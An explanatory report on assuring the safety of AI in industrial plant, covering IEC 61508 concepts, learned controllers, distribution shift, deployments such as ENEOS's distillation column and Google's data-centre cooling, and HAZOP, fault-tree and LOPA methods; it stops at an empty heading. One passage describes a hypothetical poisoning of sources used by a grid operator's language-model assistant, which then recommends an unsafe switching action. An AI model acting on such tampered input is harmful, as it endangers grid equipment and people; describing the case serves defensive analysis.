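# Assuring the Safety of AI in Infrastructure and Industrial Plant: Engineering Reliability Methods and the Case for Joint Assurance

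## What does it mean to assure a physical system that contains AI?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can check, that equipment is safe enough to use. Engineers have done this for decades for chemical plants, power stations, railways and aircraft, and have written their methods into standards. The most general is IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, which car makers and railways have since adapted to their own needs. More recently, companies have begun to use machine learning in the same kinds of plant, where software that learned its behaviour from data gives advice, watches for faults or sets valves. The standards were developed for parts whose behaviour somebody had specified, and both safety engineers and AI researchers are now asking how far the methods can extend to software that learned its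 behaviour instead.

### A reactor and its controls

A plant might contain a tank of chemicals that give off heat as they react. If the heat does not leave fast enough, the tank warms, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. To prevent this, cooling water flows through a jacket around the tank.

A sensor in the tank sends the temperature to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target and moves an actuator, in this case the motorised valve that admits cooling water. Most controllers of this kind follow a short rule known as PID:

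valve opening = K₁ × (error now) + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (rate at which the error is changing)

The error is how many degrees the tank is above its target, and an engineer chooses the three constants. Real reactors often stack several such loops. In the polymerisation reactor of *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a slow outer controller calculates target temperatures for the jacket and an external heat exchanger, and two much faster controllers track those targets.

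A human operator watches the temperatures, pressures and valve positions on a display, and an alarm sounds when a reading leaves its normal range. The operator is a useful but fallible safeguard. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the typical chance that an operator fails to respond correctly at one in ten, even in a well-designed system.

The emergency trip is separate from all this, with its own temperature sensor, computer and shutdown valve on the feed pipe. When the temperature passes a limit set well above the normal range, the trip closes that valve, whatever the controller and the operator are doing. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, states the rule that the safety system must share no sensor, logic or valve with normal control. If the reactor's trip and controller shared a sensor that stuck at a low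 reading, the controller would cut the cooling and the trip would not activate, because both would get the same false reading. If the trip fails as well, a mechanical relief valve opens once the pressure gets too high. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing.

### What the words mean

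IEC 61508 defines some everyday words precisely, and the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats its definitions. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of chemicals that could undergo a runaway reaction. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a plant can be safe in this sense and still carry some risk.

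Assurance then depends on what level of risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art, but the definition doesn't specify who must accept it. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), setting the level requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and the level varies with how a system is used. For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military use. Once the level is set, engineers can calculate the reactor's risk and check whether it is tolerable.

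A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard cannot cause harm. The reactor is in a safe state when its feed is shut off and its contents are cool. Closing the feed valve may not be enough, because the chemicals already in the tank keep reacting. Some plants therefore inject a substance that stops the reaction, or start emergency cooling. HSE warn that active measures like these depend heavily on power and other utilities. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens, such as closing the feed valve at high temperature. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on these functions working correctly. The rest comes from other measures, above all designing out the hazard, for instance by diluting the chemicals until a runaway reaction is impossible. IEC 61508 ranks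 designing out the hazard ahead of any protective device.

### Why a reliable plant can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a stated time and under stated conditions. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) argue that a plant made of reliable components can still be unsafe. Their example is an accident at a batch reactor in England, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. It was specified to hold its outputs constant and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst to the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water.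 It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, so a more reliable computer would not have prevented the accident.

Conversely, a part can fail often and hurt nobody. Suppose the shutdown valve on the feed pipe sometimes closes without a command. The company loses production, but the reactor goes to its safe state. *Failures and Failure Classification*, teaching material by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, classes this as a safe failure under IEC 61508. When the same valve fails to close on command, the failure is dangerous, and it can stay hidden until the next test or until the trip needs the valve. A single failure rate would mix the two, so engineers need to know which way the valve fails as well as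 how often.

Unwanted shutdowns carry some danger because each one means a restart. The reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands exploded in 2014 while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that an automatic protection system had closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas building up in the plant. The system did what its designers intended. Leveson uses the case to promote her own method of hazard analysis, and she grants that many accidents still begin with a broken part. But her narrower point, that counting broken parts would have missed both of these accidents, seems hard to dispute.

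### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 sorts failures by cause. A random failure is a hardware failure that results from physical degradation, such as a worn seal or a corroded relay contact, and occurs at an unpredictable time. Engineers can still estimate how likely it is. If 5 in every 1,000 relays of a given type fail each year, an engineer can estimate that any one of them has about a 0.5% chance of failing in a year and use that figure in further calculations.

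A systematic failure results from a flaw in specification, design or procedure, and only a change to one of these will remove it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of a valve installed backwards and a gas detector with its protective cover left on. The instruction to the English computer is another. Such a failure happens when some condition triggers an earlier mistake, and it will happen again whenever that condition recurs, even if the part is replaced with an identical one. Any probability of failure is the probability of the triggering condition, which depends on how and where people use the part. A part that has worked well under one set of conditions may therefore fail under another.

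Systematic flaws cause a good share of accidents. *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'*, a news report on HSE's case-study collection *Out of control* (2003), gives the primary causes of 34 control system incidents. Inadequate specification caused 44% of them, and changes made after the system entered service caused 20%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

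Software has shifted the balance further towards systematic failures, because it does not wear out. ISO/IEC describe how the focus of functional safety moved from random hardware failures towards systematic ones as programmable equipment spread. A learned component is also software, so its errors are mostly systematic, and the same trained network will normally repeat a mistake when given the same input. But the usual defences against systematic failure, such as design reviews and tests that trace back to each requirement, start from a written specification.

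### How a learned component is made

Suppose the company replaces the PID rule with a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller, built for a simulated reactor of about seven cubic metres with a cooling jacket. The network takes the tank and jacket temperatures and outputs a valve opening between 0 and 1. A conventional controller then moves the valve to that position.

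The network learned by trial and error. It tried a valve opening, the simulator worked out the reactor's response over the next ten seconds while the temperature of the incoming feed varied at random around 66 °C, and the result earned a score:

score = −u² − 1,000,000 × (C − C*)²

Here u is the valve opening, C is the concentration of unreacted chemical in the tank and C* is the desired concentration. The factor of a million is there because errors in concentration are only around a thousandth. In training, later moments in each run also counted for more than early ones. An algorithm adjusted the weights so that openings with better scores became more likely, and the cycle repeated. The finished controller scored an average of −0.84 per step, compared with −0.90 for a network that had learned only from steady conditions and −3.23 for a conventional scheme with a fixed temperature target.

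So the method worked by the economic measure that Zhuo and colleagues chose. But the formula has no term for overheating, so the controller's behavior near a runaway is only a by-product of optimizing for concentration and valve position.

Developers train many learned components on labelled examples instead of by trial and error. They collect inputs paired with the correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on those examples. The National Academies note that even zero error on the training examples would not guarantee zero error on new ones.

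With either method, people choose the inputs, the data or simulator, and the score, and the algorithm finds the weights. Nobody writes down what the component should do at each combination of inputs. If an assessor asks why the valve opens to 0.43 at a certain pair of temperatures, the answer is that weights giving that output scored well. An engineer could plot the whole response of a two-input network on a sheet of paper and look for anything odd, but this is not possible for larger networks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that networks often have millions or even billions of weights, and that developers can only hope that a system that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones.

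### When conditions change

That hope depends on the plant continuing to resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component learned from and the conditions it meets in use, and it happens constantly in industrial plant. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), on estimating the quality of silicon wafers from factory sensor readings, lists ageing equipment as a gradual cause, and maintenance, process adjustments and sensor calibration drift as abrupt ones.

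In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on January data from a 660-megawatt thermal power plant. The networks used eight temperature and oxygen readings to predict the pressure drop of the exhaust gas across an air preheater. Their predictions accounted for about 98% of the variation in January data held back for testing. Between 7 and 10 April the networks crossed the failure threshold, defined as a daily error above twice the test error three times in a row. By then the readings had moved to different ranges and the relationships between them had changed. The interval between readings had also gone from ten minutes to eight, which Ashraf and colleagues name as another possible cause, so the study does not establish how much of the failure was due to the plant itself. These networks only monitored the plant, but a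 controller with the same weakness would have been moving valves based on wrong predictions.

Assumptions can also become outdated in conventional engineering. At Moerdijk, tests had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, and according to Leveson nobody tested it again. A person could have written down and checked that assumption, but with a learned component it is often unclear which features of January the predictions relied on.

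### Who has to be convinced

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use has to be stated because evidence about a reactor in normal operation may have little bearing on its safety during a restart. The confidence is justified only if someone outside the project can examine the grounds for it, which engineers set out in a document called an assurance case.

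Several parties have to accept those grounds. The company that runs the plant must be satisfied before starting the plant up, since its workers are closest to the tank. An independent assessor with no stake in the project's schedule checks the design and the evidence. The regulator then makes its own judgement. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* explains that, under the British rules for major accident hazards, the authorities examine a company's safety report to help decide whether its precautions are seriously deficient.

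The public also has a say, and may not reason as engineers do. Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, but Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster (quoted in Bloomfield and Rushby). If people near a chemical plant feel the same way about a learned controller, matching the old controller's safety record will not be enough.

All of these parties will ask how the controller can fail, how often, and what happens to the reactor when it does. The answers for a relay come from failure records, and those for conventional software come largely from a specification that reviewers can read and test against. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assuring critical parts requires near-complete understanding of how they behave, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. Even if that standard is too strict, engineers still need evidence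 about how a part fails, and this evidence is hard to get for a learned component.

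## Where is AI used in infrastructure and plant, and how much does it control?

How much evidence a learned component needs depends on what the plant allows it to do. A network that predicts when a pump will wear out can waste money or miss a warning, while a network that moves a valve can start an accident by itself. So it helps to sort uses by authority, meaning how directly the component's output changes the physical equipment. For the reactor with the cooling jacket, the levels might look like this:

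1. Analysing data offline: a model studies last month's temperature records and estimates when the cooling pump will need maintenance.
2. Advising an operator: the model recommends a valve opening on a screen, and the operator decides whether to use it.
3. Adjusting set points within limits: the model chooses a target temperature from a range that engineers have fixed, and the PID controller moves the valve.
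4. Controlling equipment directly: the model sends the valve opening itself.
5. Forming part of a safety function: the model decides, or helps to decide, when the emergency trip closes the feed valve.

The danger doesn't rise evenly from one level of control to the next. If engineers allow too wide a range of set points, the range may include temperatures at which the reaction runs away. An operator who accepts every recommendation has in practice given the model control of the valve.

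### Where the models sit in the network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a stack of layers with sensors and valves at the bottom and office computers at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, gives examples of AI at each layer.

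| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and other actuators | Data for training predictive models or spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' displays and the systems behind them | Models that find early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
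| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and stored plant data | Models that predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data for threats and anomalies |

Most AI models on levels 0 to 3 are predictive, which means they turn sensor readings into a number or a category. Large language models are typically used on levels 4 and 5 and may work with data copied from the operational technology. CISA and its partners advise strongly against using language models for safety decisions. Their table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how many plants use AI in any of these ways.

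The layer a component runs in also doesn't determine how much it controls. Google's cooling controller, described below, runs in the cloud and still adjusts the equipment in the building. A language model that only gives advice can affect equipment through the person who acts on it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity company whose language-model assistant draws on manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action on the grid. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms carries it out.

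### Three roles in relation to safety functions

ISO/IEC distinguish uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. AI can be part of the safety function, control equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, or help engineers design the safety function.

A neural network that reads the reactor's sensors and triggers the trip would be part of the safety function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for functions at safety integrity level 2 or above, on a scale from 1 to 4 where 4 is the strictest. None of the deployments described below uses a learned component in a safety function. Whether AI is already used in safety functions depends on the definition, though, because CISA and its partners class some conventional safety systems as "non-machine-learning-based AI" on the grounds that their fixed algorithms make decisions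 automatically.

The reactor with a learned controller and a conventional trip is an example of AI-controlled equipment with a non-AI safety function. The ISO/IEC usage level for such equipment depends on whether the AI can affect the safety function. If engineers have separated the two well enough to prevent this, the AI is at usage level D. If the AI has an indirect effect, for example by changing how often the safety function must act, it is at level C. A learned reactor controller would normally be at level C even if it shared no parts with the trip, because poor control would let the tank overheat more often, and the trip would have to act each time.

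This classification can be less clear for advisory tools. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result. A separate conventional system performs the emergency shutdown, so the paper assigns the model to level D. That seems right as far as the shutdown is concerned, because the shutdown system works the same way whatever the model predicts. But operators also act on the prediction. If the display showed a room as clear when it was full of hydrogen, somebody might walk in, and the shutdown system's independence would not prevent that.

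AI can also affect safety without running in the plant. An engineer could ask a language model to list the ways the reactor might overheat, or to write the program for the trip. Any mistake the engineer missed would become a systematic failure. If the list left out a blocked cooling pipe, for instance, the plant might have no safety function against it. ISO/IEC define this role but give no measurements of how well AI tools perform it. The most useful figures would be how many hazards a model misses that an experienced team finds, and how often it writes faulty controller code that gets past review.

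Engineers may already be using language models in this way without telling anyone. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved or undocumented use "shadow AI", and their examples from infrastructure include troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents. An assessor checking a trip program may therefore not know that a language model wrote part of it. CISA and its partners also expect suppliers to sell more devices with built-in AI for engineering and modifying controls, which would make the practice more common.

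### A distillation column in Japan

The chemical company ENEOS Materials has given a learned component direct control of a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Attempts to automate this with PID and more advanced conventional controllers had failed. In 2020 the company's predecessor began a project with Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, to try reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier for the simulated reactor.

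Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies increased the controller's authority in stages. Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator built with plant data, and went back to training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. The controller then ran the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 840 hours, no operator had to take over, and the column made no substandard product.

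ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, after a field test of almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which are automatic blocks on dangerous actions. Operators can switch the AI off and return to conventional control. In Sakura's words, the AI "was never the only safety barrier". But it isn't always obvious when to switch the AI off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving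 the valves in ways they had never thought of. The operators had little experience to help them judge whether an unfamiliar movement was clever or the start of a fault.

Yokogawa calls the product "autonomous control AI" because it works out a control method independently and can handle some new situations. ISO/IEC reserve "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals or operating domain without outside control. On their scale, the ENEOS controller is closer to "conditional automation", in which a system performs a specific task and someone is ready to take over.

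Four years of routine operation is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but all these accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. None says how often an alarm or interlock had to act, which would be better evidence about safety than the steam savings. The accounts also differ on a point relevant to distribution shift. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. The later case study describes a new version of the model that began work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns, but if they were the same, the announcement overstates the model's robustness to changes in the plant.

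### Cooling in data centres

Google gave AI direct control of cooling in several data centres in 2018. Since 2016 the company had used a system, developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind, that only recommended changes. Operators complained that making the changes took too much effort and asked whether the system could make them automatically.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how the successor works. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system rejects any action it has low confidence in. It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators and picks the one that should use the least energy. The data centre's own control system then checks that action against a second set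 of limits before carrying it out. If the AI violates a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

Energy savings, measured against past performance, rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

Other writers have been cautious about Google's numbers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions criticism that the 40% saving reported for the 2016 system had not been peer reviewed and could not be reproduced. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, a company that advises and certifies data centres, warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may tell operators little about their own sites. It is also unclear what kind of AI Google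 used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because no public primary source shows that it is.

The survey relies instead on live trials in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, a building-management company. The AI handled supervisory control, deciding when to switch chillers on and what set points to give the existing controllers. The researchers trained it offline because experimenting on a live building would have been expensive and unsafe. More recently, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* reported that reinforcement learning saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

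Data centres are a relatively low-risk place to try AI control. An overheated server hall can damage equipment and interrupt services, but it is less likely to injure people than an overheated reactor. Success in data centres is therefore weak evidence for giving AI the same authority in a chemical plant.

### Electricity grids and railways

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has also moved from AI that advises operators to AI that acts automatically. Generation and consumption must match at all times to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they don't, Swissgrid activates control energy, which is extra or reduced generation that it can call on at short notice. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the company first gave operators an AI tool that recommended what to activate. They were sceptical and rarely used it, partly because it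 took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, a team turned the tool into an autopilot that estimates how much control energy the grid needs, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval.

It is hard to tell how much of Swissgrid's reported savings is due to the AI. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, and credits both the autopilot and improved procurement processes. The news service Swissinfo attributes savings of €20 million to the AI. These financial results do not show whether the grid's frequency became more or less stable. As a safeguard, Steiner says, operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. He mentions no automatic limits or fallback like Google's, although a short article for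 the public might well leave them out.

Following the AI's advice took so much work at Google and Swissgrid that both companies automated the task. A plan to keep a human in the loop may therefore not last, even if nothing goes wrong. ENEOS, by contrast, used its six-month advisory phase to decide whether the controller was ready.

Other grid tools still only advise operators. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, built one to prevent overloaded power lines by changing how substations connect them. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covers nine substations. Each evening, the tool tests the possible connections for the next day with a simplified calculation, searches for good sequences and narrows them down to about 20–30 plans. TenneT's existing operational simulator then checks these plans in more detail, and an operator chooses one.

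Viebahn and colleagues list artificial intelligence among their paper's keywords, but this version of GridOptions uses calculation and search and is not trained on data. Engineers can therefore inspect its rules in a way they cannot inspect a neural network's weights. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* still cites GridOptions as one of the first AI-based tools in such control rooms, so counts of AI in the grid may include systems without any learned component.

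In a pilot project on German railways, software at DB InfraGO, which runs the tracks, identifies conflicts between trains and proposes solutions, such as letting one train overtake another (Richta, 2025). A dispatcher accepts or rejects each proposal. A signaller then checks that an accepted change is safe and carries it out. Poor proposals can cause delays, but an unsafe one would take effect only if both the dispatcher and the signaller failed to stop it.

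A related tool helps dispatchers on Deutsche Bahn's urban lines during disruptions. Pitane Blue (2023), a transport news site, reported that the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main area. That figure measures punctuality, and the report gives no method for estimating the avoided delay.

### How common each level is

*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked 613 data centre owners and operators which decisions they would leave to an AI system adequately trained on historical data. Of these, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, and 65% would trust it with predictive maintenance. Only 31% would let it choose settings such as cooling set points within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%.

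These answers measure willingness, and actual use may be quite different. The question didn't specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that some respondents were judging by reports about consumer chatbots, and expect opinions to change as operators gain experience with specialised tools. Chemical companies or railways might answer differently, since their accidents can kill people.

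Suppliers appear readier for AI than their customers. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of data-centre suppliers said they offered AI features and another 25% said they were developing them, most commonly for cooling optimisation and energy management. But buyers may never switch these features on, or may use them only for advice.

The published cases suggest, as the survey does, that AI is used much more for analysis and advice than for direct control, but they are a poor sample. Donnellan and colleagues report that few data-centre companies have experience with specialised AI, and that those that do are reluctant to share results in case they lose a competitive advantage. The companies that do publish often have a product to sell or a success to announce. Trials that ended because the controller behaved badly are probably the least likely to be published, although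 they would be the most useful to a safety assessor.

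## How do engineers show that conventional plant is safe enough?

To judge what a learned controller changes, an assessor first needs a baseline, which here is the same reactor with an ordinary PID controller and no AI. To establish how safe such a plant is, engineers list what could go wrong, work out how each part can fail, calculate how often failures would combine into an accident, and then compare the result with a target. The reactor figures below are realistic in size but don't come from a real plant.

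### Searching for hazards

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured series of meetings about a design. The procedure appears in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which also publishes IEC 61508. The inputs are accurate drawings of the plant and a statement of the design intent, meaning how the designer wants each part to behave. A trained leader takes specialists from several disciplines through the plant one part at a time. They pick a property of the part, such as the flow of cooling water, and combine it with a fixed list of guide words. Each combination suggests a way in which the plant could depart from the design intent. For the reactor's cooling water, some of the results might be:

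| Guide word | Deviation | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The pump stops and no water flows | The tank heats up and the reaction may run away |
| More | Too much water flows | The reaction stalls and unreacted chemicals build up, ready to react all at once when the tank warms |
| Less | Scale narrows the pipe | The tank runs hot, perhaps only in summer |
| As well as | Water leaks through the jacket into the tank | The water may react with the contents |
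| Reverse | Water drains back when the supply pressure drops | Part of the jacket runs dry |
| Other than | Somebody connects steam instead of water | The jacket heats the tank |
| Late | The flow increases only after the reaction has sped up | The cooling cannot catch up |

For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The leader usually strikes out combinations that make no sense beforehand to save time. The resulting worksheet lists the deviations with their causes, consequences and any recommended actions, but no probabilities. Teaching material from the University of Idaho describes HAZOP as a qualitative method that aims to stimulate the participants' imagination.

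The accident at the English batch reactor, where the computer held the cooling water flow low just after adding catalyst, was a "less" or "late" deviation. A team could have found this hazard on paper by asking what would happen if the cooling stayed low at that moment. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the team would have had to ask about that particular minute of the batch.

The main assumption is that the drawings and the design intent are complete and correct. The IEC warns that most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions, so the team itself has to bring up extreme weather, abnormal stoppages and corrosion. Bloomfield and Rushby add that even the best methods of hazard analysis depend on the skill of the people using them. If nobody thinks of a hazard at this stage, the later calculations will leave it out.

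### Finding out how each part can fail

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a component and works forward to the consequences, whereas a HAZOP starts from a deviation and looks for causes. The analysis requires a list of components and the known ways each type fails. For each way a component can fail, an engineer records the effect on the plant, how someone would notice the failure and, if there are data, how often it happens.

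For the reactor's shutdown valve, the engineer would list closing without a command as a safe failure and sticking open as a dangerous one. Some dangerous failures can be detected at once, for example when a broken wire sends the trip's computer a signal outside the possible range, but a stuck valve cannot. The analysis produces a table of such failures, which engineers use to estimate λ, the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden. This rate matters most in the later calculations.

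This analysis normally covers one failure at a time, on the assumption that single failures are what matter, so it can miss accidents that need two failures together. It would probably also have missed the English accident, in which every component worked as specified.

### Combining the failures

A fault tree shows how causes can combine to produce an event the engineer wants to avoid, such as a runaway that bursts the tank. The engineer starts with that event and works backwards to its causes, using the HAZOP worksheet and the failure data. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

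The trip fails if its sensor, its computer or its valve fails, so an OR gate joins these three. Suppose their respective chances of being out of action when the reactor needs them are 0.0022, 0.0005 and 0.0061. Adding these gives 0.0088 as the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, justify the addition for independent parts that rarely fail. The sum slightly overstates the risk because it counts twice the rare cases in which two parts are out of action together.

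The engineer multiplies the probabilities of the events that feed an AND gate. A tank bursts only if the controller, the operator, the trip and the relief valve all fail, so the calculated probability of a burst is the product of four small probabilities, which is tiny.

The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the accident. With separate equipment, each of the reactor's cut sets contains four failures. But if the controller, the alarm and the trip all read the same temperature sensor, one cut set contains only two failures, a sensor stuck at a low reading and a jammed relief valve. An engineer can see this without any failure data, so the cut sets are often more useful than the final probability.

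Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate assumes that the failures are independent unless the engineer has drawn a link between them. An engineer who forgets that two devices share a power supply will get a failure probability that is much too low.

### Deciding how much risk is tolerable

A calculated frequency means little without a target to compare it with. ISO/IEC's definition ties tolerable risk to the current state of the art, whereas IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the version of IEC 61508 for chemical works and similar plants, ties it to "the current values of society". The state of the art can improve without any change in those values, for example when a better trip comes on the market.

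In Britain the main test is whether a company has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company must keep adding precautions until the cost, time and trouble of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Ladkin (2008) notes that English law requires this and that HSE uses IEC 61508 as a measure of whether a safety-critical system meets this test. Other countries have used different tests. French railways have required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

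ALARP doesn't set a numerical risk limit, so companies choose their own, often a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given person dies. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found this figure in many of the 15 risk studies it covered from British fuel storage sites. It was often unclear what the figure applied to. A person on such a site faces many hazards, and a limit for all of them together is much stricter than the same limit for one tank. A single accident that could kill dozens of people may also need a stricter limit than the risk to any one person would suggest.

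For the reactor, suppose the company decides that its most exposed worker should face at most a 10⁻⁵ chance of death per year from process accidents. The plant has five serious hazards, and the company divides the allowance equally among them. If it assumes that a burst tank would always kill the worker, the target for this hazard is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or an average of one burst in 500,000 years.

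The acceptable level of risk also changes over time. The National Academies point out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than people accept from aircraft today, and that too strict a limit can hold back innovation.

### Counting the layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified calculation for one hazardous scenario. According to Chambers's *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. Some companies wanted a quick way to decide which scenarios needed a full risk calculation.

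The inputs are a scenario from the HAZOP, the frequency of the event that starts it, the PFD of each safeguard and the target. The engineer multiplies the starting frequency by the PFDs of the existing safeguards. For the reactor without its trip:

control failure 0.1 per year × operator fails to respond 0.1 × relief valve fails 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ runaways per year

This counts only runaways that the relief valve fails to contain. The target is 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the trip has to stop all but a small fraction of them:

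required PFD = 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.02

The output is this gap between the existing plant and the target. If the existing safeguards had met the target, the company could have stopped there.

Standards limit some of the inputs. Chambers explains that under IEC 61511 an engineer may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 per year. The reactor's figure of 0.1 is therefore close to the lowest that an engineer could claim for its controller, however reliable it was. Likewise, an engineer may not claim a PFD below 0.1 for an alarm or trip that doesn't conform to the standard.

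LOPA's main assumption is that each safeguard works independently of the starting event and of the other safeguards. If the reactor's alarm used the controller's sensor, a stuck sensor could cause the control failure and silence the alarm too. The operator would then have no alarm to respond to, so the engineer would have to replace the operator's 0.1 with 1. The frequency would rise to 10⁻³ per year and the required PFD would fall to 0.002.

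The method also assumes that the engineer has included every important cause. Chambers gives the example of a petrol tank that might overflow and explode. One of five causes is that an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank. He puts the chance of this at 1 in 200 per delivery, or 0.25 times a year with 50 deliveries. He multiplies this frequency by the chances of ignition (0.8) and of weather calm enough for a vapour cloud to form (0.03), and by 0.1 for each of three safeguards, to get 6 × 10⁻⁶ explosions per year. The target is 10⁻⁷ because the explosion could kill members of the public, so a new trip would need a PFD of 0.017.

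Two of the other causes require the same PFD, and the remaining two require less demanding ones. But any of the five can make the tank overflow, so their frequencies must be added. The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the trip needs a PFD of 0.0046. Chambers has seen many studies that considered only one cause, often because the analyst took one line from a HAZOP worksheet without looking for others that led to the same accident.

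### Assigning a SIL and checking the trip

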